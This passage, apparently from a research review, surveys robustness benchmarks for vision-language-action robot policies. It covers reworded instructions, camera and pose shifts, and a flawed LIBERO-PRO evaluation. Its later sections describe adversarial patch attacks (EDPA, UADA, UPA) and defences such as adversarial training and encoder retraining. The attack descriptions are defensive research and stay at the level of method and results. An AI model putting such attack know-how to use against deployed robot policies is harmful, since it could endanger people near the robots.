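If policies fail on reworded instructions because they were trained on one sentence per task, the failure could happen in two ways. The network's features might no longer identify the task, or they might identify it in a form that the later layers can't use. Yin and Zhang argue for the second. They ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase and, just before the last block of the action network, replaced the features from its language backbone with those from the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%.

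The swap shows that the last block works when it gets familiar features, but not that the paraphrase's own features contained the task, because the swap brings that information in from outside. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which rewording typically shifts the features, and removed those directions when the policy ran on the two remaining tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90%. This procedure adds no information about which task the user wants, so that information must already have been in the features. However, the test had only 20 rollouts.

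Yin and Zhang blame processing the instruction and the image together. Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-Binding, sends the instruction through T5, a frozen text-only language model, and trains a new action network on T5's output. With no paraphrases in the training data, the method raised VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5 improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

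Yin and Zhang call the cause architectural. Li, Tan and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, at least for OpenVLA, since they changed only the sentences and not the architecture. The architectural explanation also fits some models better than others. Swapping features at the best single layer corrected 97% of the difference in VLA-Adapter's actions, but only 31% in π0.5's and 10% in SmolVLA's, so the last two have no single layer where the meaning gets lost.

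Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for such places in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. They used activation patching. The researchers run the model on a corrupted instruction, replace the activations *a* of one layer *ℓ* with those from the clean instruction, and measure how the error *M* in the predicted actions changes:

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}).$$

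A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the action. Across 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's ten long tasks, synonyms and the names of objects that weren't in the scene had little effect. Reversing a direction, such as replacing "left" with "right", had the largest effect.

If a policy moves in much the same way after the instruction names an absent object, it is probably inferring the task from the image. The test suite makes this more likely. When Li, Tan and colleagues gave π0.5 the wrong instruction on the same ten tasks, its successes fell by only 39%, compared with 100% on LIBERO-Goal. Synonyms may therefore have a stronger effect when the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured prediction error on recordings, without running the robot.

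Their first pass over the layers used a faster, gradient-based approximation of patching. Its results had a correlation of 0.95 with those of real patching for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 for π0.5. So for π0.5, only the results from layers they patched directly are good evidence of where language acts.

### Some steps depend on language more than others

In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. OpenVLA-OFT lost 32 to 46 points on average across the four suites, depending on the language, and π0.5 lost 36 to 42. On LIBERO-Goal, both policies fell to between 6% and 17%, close to the 10% expected from random choice.

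To find out when the instruction matters, the researchers compared how strongly each action responds to small changes in the language tokens and in the image tokens. A translated instruction shifts the model's internal features most at the steps that respond most to language. While the robot worked, the researchers corrected these features by moving them towards similar ones recorded under English instructions. Correcting only the language-sensitive steps raised π0.5's average success over the nine languages from 57% to 81%, while correcting the same number of random steps raised it to 65%. Correcting every step also gave 81%, so the remaining steps apparently didn't need the correction.

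In 100 failed rollouts examined, the first fatal error was moving to the wrong target in 53 and a bad grasp in 18. We would expect this if the instruction mainly selects the object and the place, and the image guides most of the later movement.

Translating a request into English before the robot moves may be an easier way to repair these failures. When Dong and colleagues translated their instructions back into English to check the translations, the policies' predictions matched those for the original wording in 98% to 99% of cases. This suggests that translating first would recover most of the loss, but they didn't test it in rollouts, and a request written by a native speaker of another language might not translate as cleanly.

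### A standard sentence in place of the user's

Watts and Cui's rules and translation into English both replace the user's instruction with a sentence that the policy handles well. The new sentence is a weak form of symbolic intermediate representation, much like the subtask that π0.5 generates, and a person could check it before the robot moves.

In the strictest form of rewriting, the system replaces the instruction with one of the training instructions, so a wrong choice sends the robot to do a different task. Li, Tan and colleagues tried this by choosing whichever of a suite's ten instructions shared the most three-letter sequences with the paraphrase. The choice was right for 95.5% of their 1,398 paraphrases, but for only 75.7% of the completely restructured LIBERO-Spatial sentences.

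They ran no rollouts with this method, but their other results allow an estimate. OpenVLA succeeds 85.6% of the time with the right instruction and 2.4% with a wrong one, so on the restructured sentences it should reach

$$0.757 \times 85.6\% + 0.243 \times 2.4\% \approx 65\%,$$

provided the tasks where the matching fails are no easier or harder than the rest. With the restructured sentences themselves it reached 37.6%. Even crude matching would help a good deal, but only as long as nobody asks for an eleventh task.

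Watts and Cui's rewriter can handle new tasks because it writes free text, but that text isn't guaranteed to keep the original instruction's meaning. Rewriting can also lower success, which fell from 36.1% to 30.5% when the rewriter without distilled rules received the standard instructions. The policy still has to interpret the new sentence, whereas a plan made of primitives would name the skill to run. Since rewriting changes only the words, it doesn't protect the policy against a patch on the table or a moved camera.

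## LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO: changed scenes, cameras and tasks

Moving the camera usually lowers a VLA's success more than rewording its instruction does. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the conditions of LIBERO's tasks in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten released policies on the changed versions. Moving the camera lowered success by 62 points on average, changing the arm's starting pose by 60, and rewording the instruction by 25. No optimiser searched for these changes, and the task itself stays the same, so they test average success under a distribution shift.

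### Seven kinds of change

| Kind | What changes | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the main camera | 62 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, jitter and similar faults in the image | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new place | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
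| Wording | Chattier or more roundabout instructions | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 23 |

Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks from these changes and sorted them into five difficulty levels based on how often four policies succeeded. A "hard" camera change is therefore one that those policies failed on, and not necessarily the largest movement.

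LIBERO-Plus reports that success rates fall from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes. That fits π0, which fell from 94% to 16% with a moved camera and to 7% with a new starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT held up better, falling from 97% to 60% with the moved camera and to 37% with the new pose. Some of the changes are larger than "modest" implies. The camera can be placed up to twice as far away, or moved around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, which is much further than an accidental knock would move it.

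Newer policies have made part of this picture out of date. In their IndustrialVLA-Bench study, Wang and colleagues ran six recent policies on the same 10,030 tasks. Three of them appear at the bottom of this table, below five from Fei and colleagues:

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1% | 4% | 15% | 29% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
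| UniVLA | 2% | 46% | 21% | 32% | 69% | 70% | 81% |
| π0 | 14% | 6% | 79% | 69% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 10% | 39% | 50% | 70% | 77% | 71% | 94% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56% | 32% | 76% | 74% | 89% | 80% | 93% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 40% | 56% | 87% | 76% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64% | 38% | 84% | 75% | 95% | 84% | 94% |
| π0.5 | 71% | 75% | 87% | 86% | 97% | 86% | 96% |

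π0.5 succeeds about five times as often as π0 with a moved camera and twelve times as often from a new starting pose. The two differ in training data and design, so the scores don't show which improvement was responsible. Camera and starting pose are still the weakest points of all three newer policies, while changes of light now cost them very little.

The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera handles camera changes better than the version without one. The benchmark moves only the main camera, so the wrist view stays familiar. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, but success was close to zero with both views black. The wrist camera gave no such advantage when the arm started in a new pose, perhaps because the camera moves with the arm and its first view is unfamiliar too.

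Layout changes either add objects to the table or move the target object. Adding objects barely affected five of the ten policies, but moving the target lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies have learned where the target usually is more than what it is.

### Two changes at once

A robot in a new home faces a different camera angle, different light and a different table at the same time. Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with no change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one change each, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, the result would be

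$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

In the first test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time without changes, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with sensor noise. If the two changes reduced success independently, it would succeed about 47% of the time with both (0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971).

Fei and colleagues measure the departure from independence as a covariance. Among successful rollouts, they ask whether the two changes occur together more or less often than their separate frequencies predict. Written out in the four success rates, with *Σ* for their sum, this covariance is

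$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\, s_{11} - s_{10}\, s_{01}}{\Sigma^2}.$$

The covariance is negative exactly when *s*₁₁ is below the value predicted by independence. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of change and every pair of them, at 2,000 rollouts each, the covariance was consistently negative. Scores for single changes therefore overestimate how well this policy copes with combined changes, even when those scores are multiplied together.

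*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark with eight test tasks and 42 kinds of change, reports much larger losses. In one case, five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts under one change and 87% to 99% under another, but only 9% to 13% under both together.

Those scores are suspiciously alike. OpenVLA-OFT scored exactly 12.5% on all three combinations that the paper highlights, which is what a policy would score if it always solved one of the eight tasks and never solved the other seven. The combinations may have made most of the tasks unsolvable. People checked every changed task in the benchmark, but they checked only 335 test cases. That is close to the 336 that eight tasks with 42 single changes each would produce, so the checks don't seem to have included combinations.

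### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy can score well by repeating what it did in training.

A task is a triple (*ℓ*, *e*, *G*), where *ℓ* is the instruction, *e* the scene and *G* the check that decides success. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. A changed instruction may paraphrase the original, which keeps the task the same, or set a new task, such as one with a different target object.

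When Zhou and colleagues moved an object further from its usual place, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero beyond about 0.4. The robot's hand tended to go to where the object had been in training.

In another task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot's hand closed on empty air. When they changed the instruction to "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot fetched the dressing in almost the same way as before.

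Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that policies replay memorised movements. But these are illustrated examples without success rates, and some support that conclusion better than others. There is no right response to "xxx", and fetching the dressing is a sensible guess in a scene where the robot has always been asked for it. Grasping at an empty spot is stronger evidence, because the camera shows that nothing is there. The same research group later wrote in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that such patterns do not by themselves establish memorisation.

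### Asked for one task, scored on another

LIBERO-PRO's lowest scores came from new tasks, on which OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of rollouts. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out a flaw in these scores, and Li and colleagues explain it in their survey of program-writing agents. LIBERO-PRO's released code takes each task's instruction from the name of the task's file, but the file keeps its old name when the benchmark changes the task. The policy may therefore receive a request for the soup while the simulator checks for the tomato sauce.

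This test was meant to distinguish a policy that follows its instruction from one that ignores it and repeats the original task. The published scores cannot distinguish them, because both policies will score near zero, even if the first follows its instruction perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues revised their paper in May 2026, some months before the RoboDuo study appeared, and the revision neither mentions nor corrects the problem. Its formula for a new task has the same mismatch, replacing *G* with a new check but keeping the original *ℓ*. The notation may just be loose, but it matches the code. The follow-up benchmark avoids the problem by keeping the goal fixed under every change.

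For their own tests, Wang and colleagues took the instruction from a field inside the task file that matches the goal. These are the success rates for π0.5, with 500 rollouts behind each of the new figures:

| Suite | New positions, published | New positions, rerun | New task, published | New task, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 20% | 63.6% | 1% | 60.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 17% | 20.0% | 1% | 25.2% |
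| LIBERO-Goal | 38% | 39.0% | 0% | 24.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 8% | 12.6% | 1% | 11.2% |

Besides changing the instruction, Wang and colleagues used their own checkpoint of π0.5, which can also contribute to the difference from the published scores. With new positions (the first row), the task still matches its file name, yet the score on LIBERO-Spatial rose by 44 points. The checkpoint may also explain some of the 60-point rise on that suite's new tasks.

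The flaw doesn't affect the results for new positions, and on three of the four suites the rerun came within five points of the published score. The claim that π0.5 fails almost completely on new tasks is wrong. It averages 30%, though that is still far below its 97% on ordinary LIBERO. With the right instructions, X-VLA averages 9% on new tasks and less than 1% with new positions, compared with 95% on ordinary LIBERO. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun OpenVLA or π0, so those policies' zeros on new tasks remain uninformative.

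The corrected scores for π0.5 are consistent with those from LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. LIBERO-Gen specifies in advance how the test distribution differs from the training distribution, instead of collecting plausible changes. In *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, π0.5 is the best policy tested, with 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. Li and colleagues note that the correction also narrows the apparent lead of program-writing agents over VLAs on LIBERO-PRO.

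### When the scene gives the task away

LIBERO-Para found that rewording instructions lowered policies' scores by 23 to 52 points, while LIBERO-Plus lists rewording among the milder changes. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies they tested in LIBERO-Plus were little affected by rewording because they weren't using the instructions much.

Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success hardly changed on LIBERO-Object, and they report a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long. The lack of a significant loss on LIBERO-Goal is hard to understand, because a policy without an instruction shouldn't be able to identify which of the ten tasks to do.

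They then replaced the target object in both the instruction and the success check, for instance asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. This test avoids LIBERO-PRO's flaw because the instruction and the check agree. It is also better evidence that a policy ignores language than any amount of rewording. A policy that recognises the scene and repeats what it learned there will handle every paraphrase, as will one that understands the instruction, so the two behave differently only when someone asks for something new in a familiar scene.

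LIBERO-Plus tests reworded instructions on four suites, and in some of them a policy can guess the task from the picture. LIBERO-Para avoids this shortcut by using only LIBERO-Goal. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites succeeds with 81% of the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus but only 64% of those in LIBERO-Para. This fits Li, Tan and colleagues' finding that a wrong instruction harms π0.5's performance far more on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Long.

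The choice of suite probably explains much of the disagreement, but the two benchmarks also reword instructions differently. LIBERO-Plus adds irrelevant chatter and describes objects indirectly, while over half of LIBERO-Para's sentences replace the object's name. In the IndustrialVLA-Bench study, all six policies scored 9 to 19 points lower on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second on LIBERO-Plus's wording test and fifth on LIBERO-Para.

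Fei and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that almost all models ignore their instructions. In their own test, rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points and π0's by 33, whereas a policy that ignored language would have scored the same. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe policies as unaffected by nonsense instructions but very sensitive to paraphrases. Both can be true if a policy relies on the instruction only when the scene alone doesn't indicate the task.

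### Good with cameras, poor with words

A policy that performs well when the scene changes may still perform badly when the instructions are reworded. Wang and colleagues compared six policies on the six visual and physical changes in LIBERO-Plus and on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Para. π0.5 had the highest average under the visual and physical changes, at 85%, but came fourth on LIBERO-Para. UnifoLM-VLA-0 came third under the visual and physical changes and first on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM, which learns to predict video as well as actions, scored 97% on ordinary LIBERO, 71% under the visual and physical changes and 51% on LIBERO-Para.

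Across the six policies, the rank correlation between visual robustness and robustness to rewording is 0.09. Ordinary LIBERO scores correlate at −0.37 with visual robustness and at 0.77 with success on LIBERO-Para. Policies with higher ordinary scores may therefore tolerate rewording better, but they show no sign of being more robust to changed scenes. With only six policies, none of these correlations is statistically significant. The policies' ordinary LIBERO scores also differ little, ranging from 96.5% to 98.1%.

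### Changes during the task

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the scene before the robot starts. In 20 of the 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an object moves, the camera shifts, an obstacle appears, or images arrive late while the robot is working. Seventeen policies lost an average of 26.5 points under these changes and 32 points under the 22 made beforehand, so changes during the task were not generally more harmful.

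Whether a change does more harm at the start or midway through a task depends on what changes. LingBot-VA, another policy that predicts video, succeeded in 57% of rollouts when an object's destination was changed before the task began, and in 29% when it was changed during the task. It succeeded in 6% when the camera was changed before the start, but in 61% when the camera was changed midway. A late camera change leaves the robot with a familiar view for part of the task, whereas moving the destination midway can undo work already in progress.

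The researchers also tested whether policies use new images after a change. In some rollouts, they kept showing the policy the last image from before the change. When an object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of rollouts with updated images and in none with the frozen image, so seeing the object's new position barely helped.

Using new images more often didn't solve the problem either. Under five kinds of change, success averaged 21.6% when the robot completed each chunk of actions before using a new image, 24.1% when it used one halfway through, and 19.2% when it used one after an eighth of the chunk.

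Pausing after the change worked much better for four of the five policies, raising their success rates by 19 to 28 points. Those rates ended up at most about three points below what they were without any change, and in some cases slightly above. Such a complete recovery is surprising, since waiting doesn't put a moved object back, and another group should repeat the experiment. The same pause lowered the success rate of the fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, by 16 points.

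### Delays and faulty body sensing

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests policies against faults inside the robot, such as delayed or dropped motor commands and errors in its sense of its own position, as well as more familiar changes to images and instructions. Seven policies were each run with 22 disturbances at three strengths, for 13,200 disturbed rollouts per policy. Success rates were 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

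Chen and colleagues compare policies by dividing each policy's success rate under disturbance by its undisturbed rate. On average, policies kept 33% of their success when something blocked part of the image, 39% when the reported position of the hand was noisy, and 48% when commands arrived late. They kept 70% when some commands were lost, and every policy coped better with lost commands than with late ones. A lost command may do little harm if the policy issues a similar one after the next image, whereas a late command moves the arm according to a scene that has already changed.

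Policies differ greatly in how much they depend on body sensing. In the most severe test of missing position data, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA kept 7% or less of their success, while the other four, including π0.5, did about as well as in the mildest test. Joint readings may help a policy recognise a false arm in the image, but a policy that relies heavily on them can fail when the readings stop.

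Irrelevant text affected the policies just as unevenly. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success when the instruction was reworded, ambiguous or misspelt, but only 0.4% when it contained a distracting second instruction. AVA-VLA had a similar drop. The other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73%, even when the distracting text was stronger.

Some of the losses in LIBERO-MOR may have little to do with the disturbances. Policies lost 22% of their success on average under even the mildest kind, an extra object in the scene, and TBD-VLA kept about 68% under both weak and strong motion blur. A loss that doesn't grow with the disturbance suggests a common cause. The limit of 220 steps per rollout may be that cause, since LIBERO's long tasks, a quarter of the total, often need more. However, Chen and colleagues describe the limit as part of the common set-up, which would make the undisturbed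 scores of up to 97% hard to reach.

### The stage at which the robot fails

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided household tasks in a simulated kitchen into two or three stages and recorded which stage the robot failed to complete. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot failed to find the first object or dropped the last one. They also paired every changed rollout with an unchanged one that had the same starting scene and random seed.

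Wang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's VLA. They kept only tasks that the policy completed at least 12 times in 20 under normal conditions, so that they wouldn't blame a change for failures that would have happened anyway. Only 4 of 16 tasks qualified. They couldn't test two other policies further because SmolVLA succeeded only once in 40 attempts and a version of π0 only twice.

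Turning the camera by up to six degrees and slightly blurring the images each lowered success by 18.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then examined the rollouts that failed when the paired rollout without the change had succeeded. With the turned camera, 19.0% of these failed in the first stage, compared with 36.4% with blur. With only 80 pairs per condition, these percentages most likely represent 4 of 21 and 8 of 22 failures, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

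Comparing the pairs also shows changes that don't appear in the average. In one camera condition, 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes but the success rate stayed the same, so four rollouts must have changed from success to failure and four from failure to success. The first unfinished stage on record is not necessarily where the problem began, because a poor grasp in one stage may cause a drop in the next.

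### From simulated changes to real ones

All of these benchmarks run in simulation, but the SIMPLER study provides a partial check on real robots, using older policies. There too, moving the camera did much more harm than changing the lighting. Patterned tabletops also did considerable harm in the real-robot tests, whereas background textures did the least harm of any change in LIBERO-Plus. These two results may not conflict, because the policies differ and LIBERO-Plus groups changes to the walls with changes to the table.

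SIMPLER didn't vary the arm's starting pose, delay commands or introduce errors into position data. For these changes, simulation can show that a policy is fragile, but performance on a real arm could drop by quite a different amount. Absolute scores are even less likely to carry over to real robots. In the RoboDuo study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned X-VLA to put four pieces of fruit into a basket with a real two-armed robot. The policy succeeded in 11 of 30 trials with no deliberate disturbances.

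## Training a policy to withstand attacks and changed conditions

Most of the policies in these benchmarks learned from clean recordings, so a noisy image or a bowl in an unusual place was new to them. An obvious remedy is to train on such disturbances. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) trained π0 and OpenVLA on recordings with disturbed images, instructions and actions. Averaged over 17 kinds of disturbance, success rates rose by 14.0 percentage points for π0 and 13.2 for OpenVLA. The gains in the paper's summary, 12.6 and 10.4 points, are smaller because they are relative to BYOVLA, an earlier defence that uses other models to find distracting parts of the image and paint over them.

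### Learning against an adversary

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights *θ* to minimise the average loss *L* on recorded inputs *x* with correct outputs *y*. Adversarial training first makes each input as harmful as possible within a set limit *Δ*, then adjusts the weights to do well on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

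The usual way to find a harmful *δ* is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss and brings *δ* back within the limit after any step that exceeds it.

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Huan Zhang and others introduced in 2020, extends the idea to this case. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities *P* that depend only on *s* and *a*. The adversary *ν* shows the agent a false state from an allowed set *B*(*s*), while the world carries on from the true one:

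$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t).$$

The policy's robust value is its expected total reward under the most harmful *ν*. A patch on the table roughly fits this model because it changes the image without moving the bowl. The fit is only rough because the adversary can choose a new disturbance in every state, while a printed patch stays the same. A push against the arm does not fit because it changes the true state.

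For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful *ν* is itself a Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning can train the attacker. The upper bound on lost reward depends on how much the policy's action probabilities vary within *B*(*s*), which is a reason to train policies to act alike on clean and disturbed inputs.

Researchers have also tried to prove that learned policies are robust. A certified defence guarantees that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the chosen action, or push the expected reward below a stated value. Some methods calculate how far each layer's output can move, while others add random noise to the input many times and combine the results. The guaranteed size tends to be small with either method, because calculated bounds get looser with every layer, strong noise hides information the policy needs, and the adversary can attack again at every step.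 Typical guarantees cover faint changes spread over the whole image, so they don't cover patches, which can change their pixels completely. *CertVLA* (2026) attempts to certify VLAs against physical attacks.

### How RobustVLA trains

Robust reinforcement learning usually needs a simulator in which the agent can practise against its adversary. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn from recordings, so Guo and colleagues apply the min-max formulation to the recordings.

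The first part of their objective disturbs the actions. In π0's flow matching, the blend of a recorded chunk *A* and noise *ε* is *A*^τ = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, and the network *v* should output *A* − *ε*. RobustVLA shifts the recorded chunk by the *δ* that the network handles worst:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta| \le 0.03} \big\lVert v(A^\tau + \tau\delta,\, o) - (A + \delta - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

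Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which keeps a network from fitting each recorded answer too exactly. The observation *o* still comes from the undisturbed recording, so the training never includes what the camera would show after a disturbed movement and can't directly teach the policy to recover from one.

The second part disturbs the observation and keeps the recorded actions as the right answer, because a noisy image or a reworded instruction doesn't change the task:

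$$L_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\eta| \le 8/255} \big\lVert v(A^\tau,\, \omega_i(o) + \eta) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here *ω*ᵢ is one kind of disturbance, such as a rotated image, and *η* is faint adversarial noise added to it. The full objective adds both parts, with equal weight, to the ordinary loss.

The remaining choice is which *ω*ᵢ to train on. Guo and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. At step *n* the procedure picks

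$$i = \arg\max_i \left[\, r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}\,\right],$$

where *r*ᵢ measures how much disturbance *i* raises the loss and *n*ᵢ counts how often the procedure has picked it. The first term favours harmful disturbances. The second grows for those it has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. Without this selection rule, average success under the 17 disturbances was 69.3% instead of 76.6%. Training π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances, without the rest of the method, gave 61.8%, slightly less than the 62.6% of π0 itself.

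### The 17 disturbances

These are average success rates on LIBERO with the π0 backbone. Without any disturbance, all three policies succeed in 95% to 96% of rollouts.

| Part disturbed | Disturbances | π0 | BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, constant offset, random flips, sudden spikes | 44.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Camera image | Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation, shift | 62.6% | 66.6% | 90.0% |
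| Surroundings | External force, extra objects, changed light | 74.8% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Instruction | New words, new sentence structure, distracting text | 80.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | | 62.6% | 64.0% | 76.6% |

Gaussian image noise and dead pixels account for almost half of the total gain for both π0 and OpenVLA. With dead pixels, π0's success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. It's easier to prepare a policy for a disturbance included in its training, and Guo and colleagues say the external force was not included. Under that force, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

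They conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA. Noise of 2.5% of the range in each action lowered π0's success to 52.4%, and 5% noise lowered it to zero. A constant error did more harm than a random one of similar size. On a scale from -1 to 1, a constant offset of 0.03 left π0 with 23.0% success, compared with 63.5% under uniform noise of up to 0.04. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, but a constant error keeps pushing the arm the same way.

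The ranking depends on how one equates a 5% error in a motor command with a 5% change to an image or a sentence, and there is no natural way to do that. In LIBERO-MOR, blocking part of the image did more harm than late or lost commands. RobustVLA's tests also leave out a new starting pose, and they imitate a moved camera only by rotating or shifting the finished image. A new starting pose and a moved camera were the two most harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus.

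For the real-robot trials, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned policies for an FR5 arm on 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks. Every method succeeded in every undisturbed trial. Under disturbance, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. More demonstrations narrowed the gap. On the first task, π0's success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%.

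The average gain on the real arm is more than four times the gain in simulation. Guo and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of demonstrations. They tested each method ten times for each combination of task and disturbance type, using the same artificial image disturbances as in simulation. The direction of the result is convincing, but another group needs to confirm its size.

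### Retraining the image encoder against patches

None of the 17 disturbances is an adversarial patch. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* pairs its EDPA attack with a defence that retrains only the image encoder. Let *E*₀ be the original encoder, *E* the new one, *x* a clean image and *x* ⊕ *δ* the same image with a patch. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12 \lVert E(x) - E_0(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \lVert E(x \oplus \delta) - E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

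The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second moves the features of attacked images closer to them. The rest of the policy needs no retraining because it still receives features like those it was trained on. The patches come from every stage of EDPA's optimisation, which restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't overfit to a single pattern.

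On OpenVLA, the average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 66%. Failure rates also fell under two attacks whose patches the encoder had not been trained on, from 97% to 78% under UADA and from 97% to 61% under UPA. Random patches then had almost no effect. On the long tasks in LIBERO-Long, 91% of rollouts still failed under EDPA.

### Moving a defence from one task to another

This retraining takes 50,000 steps for each policy. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse the result on other tasks. They defined the defence update for task *i* as *Δ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢᴿ − *θ*ᵢ, where *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ᵢᴿ are the encoder's weights before and after the defence. They computed updates for LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object and added them to LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long policies that had no adversarial training.

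Averaging the two updates worked less well than using the one from LIBERO-Spatial alone. The updates point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.09, so they partly cancel. They have an average length of 10.6, but their average has a length of only 7.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average and stretch it to the mean length of the *M* updates:

$$\Delta = r\,\frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i, \qquad r = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert.$$

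They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT with an EDPA patch in each of its two camera images. In the "fixed" test the attacker made the patches on the undefended policy. In the "adaptive" test the attacker optimised new ones against the defended policy, with the same budget of 50,000 steps. These are success rates over 500 rollouts:

| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, no patch | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
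|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Update from LIBERO-Spatial | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Stretched average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Defence trained on the task itself | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The transferred defence works about as well as one trained on the task itself. The rule multiplies the average by 1.35, but the factor does not have to be exact. A factor of 1.41 gave 93.6% success on LIBERO-Goal under the fixed patches, and the difference from the result at 1.35 could be due to chance. A factor of 2 lowered success to 74.2% with the patches and to 86.4% without them.

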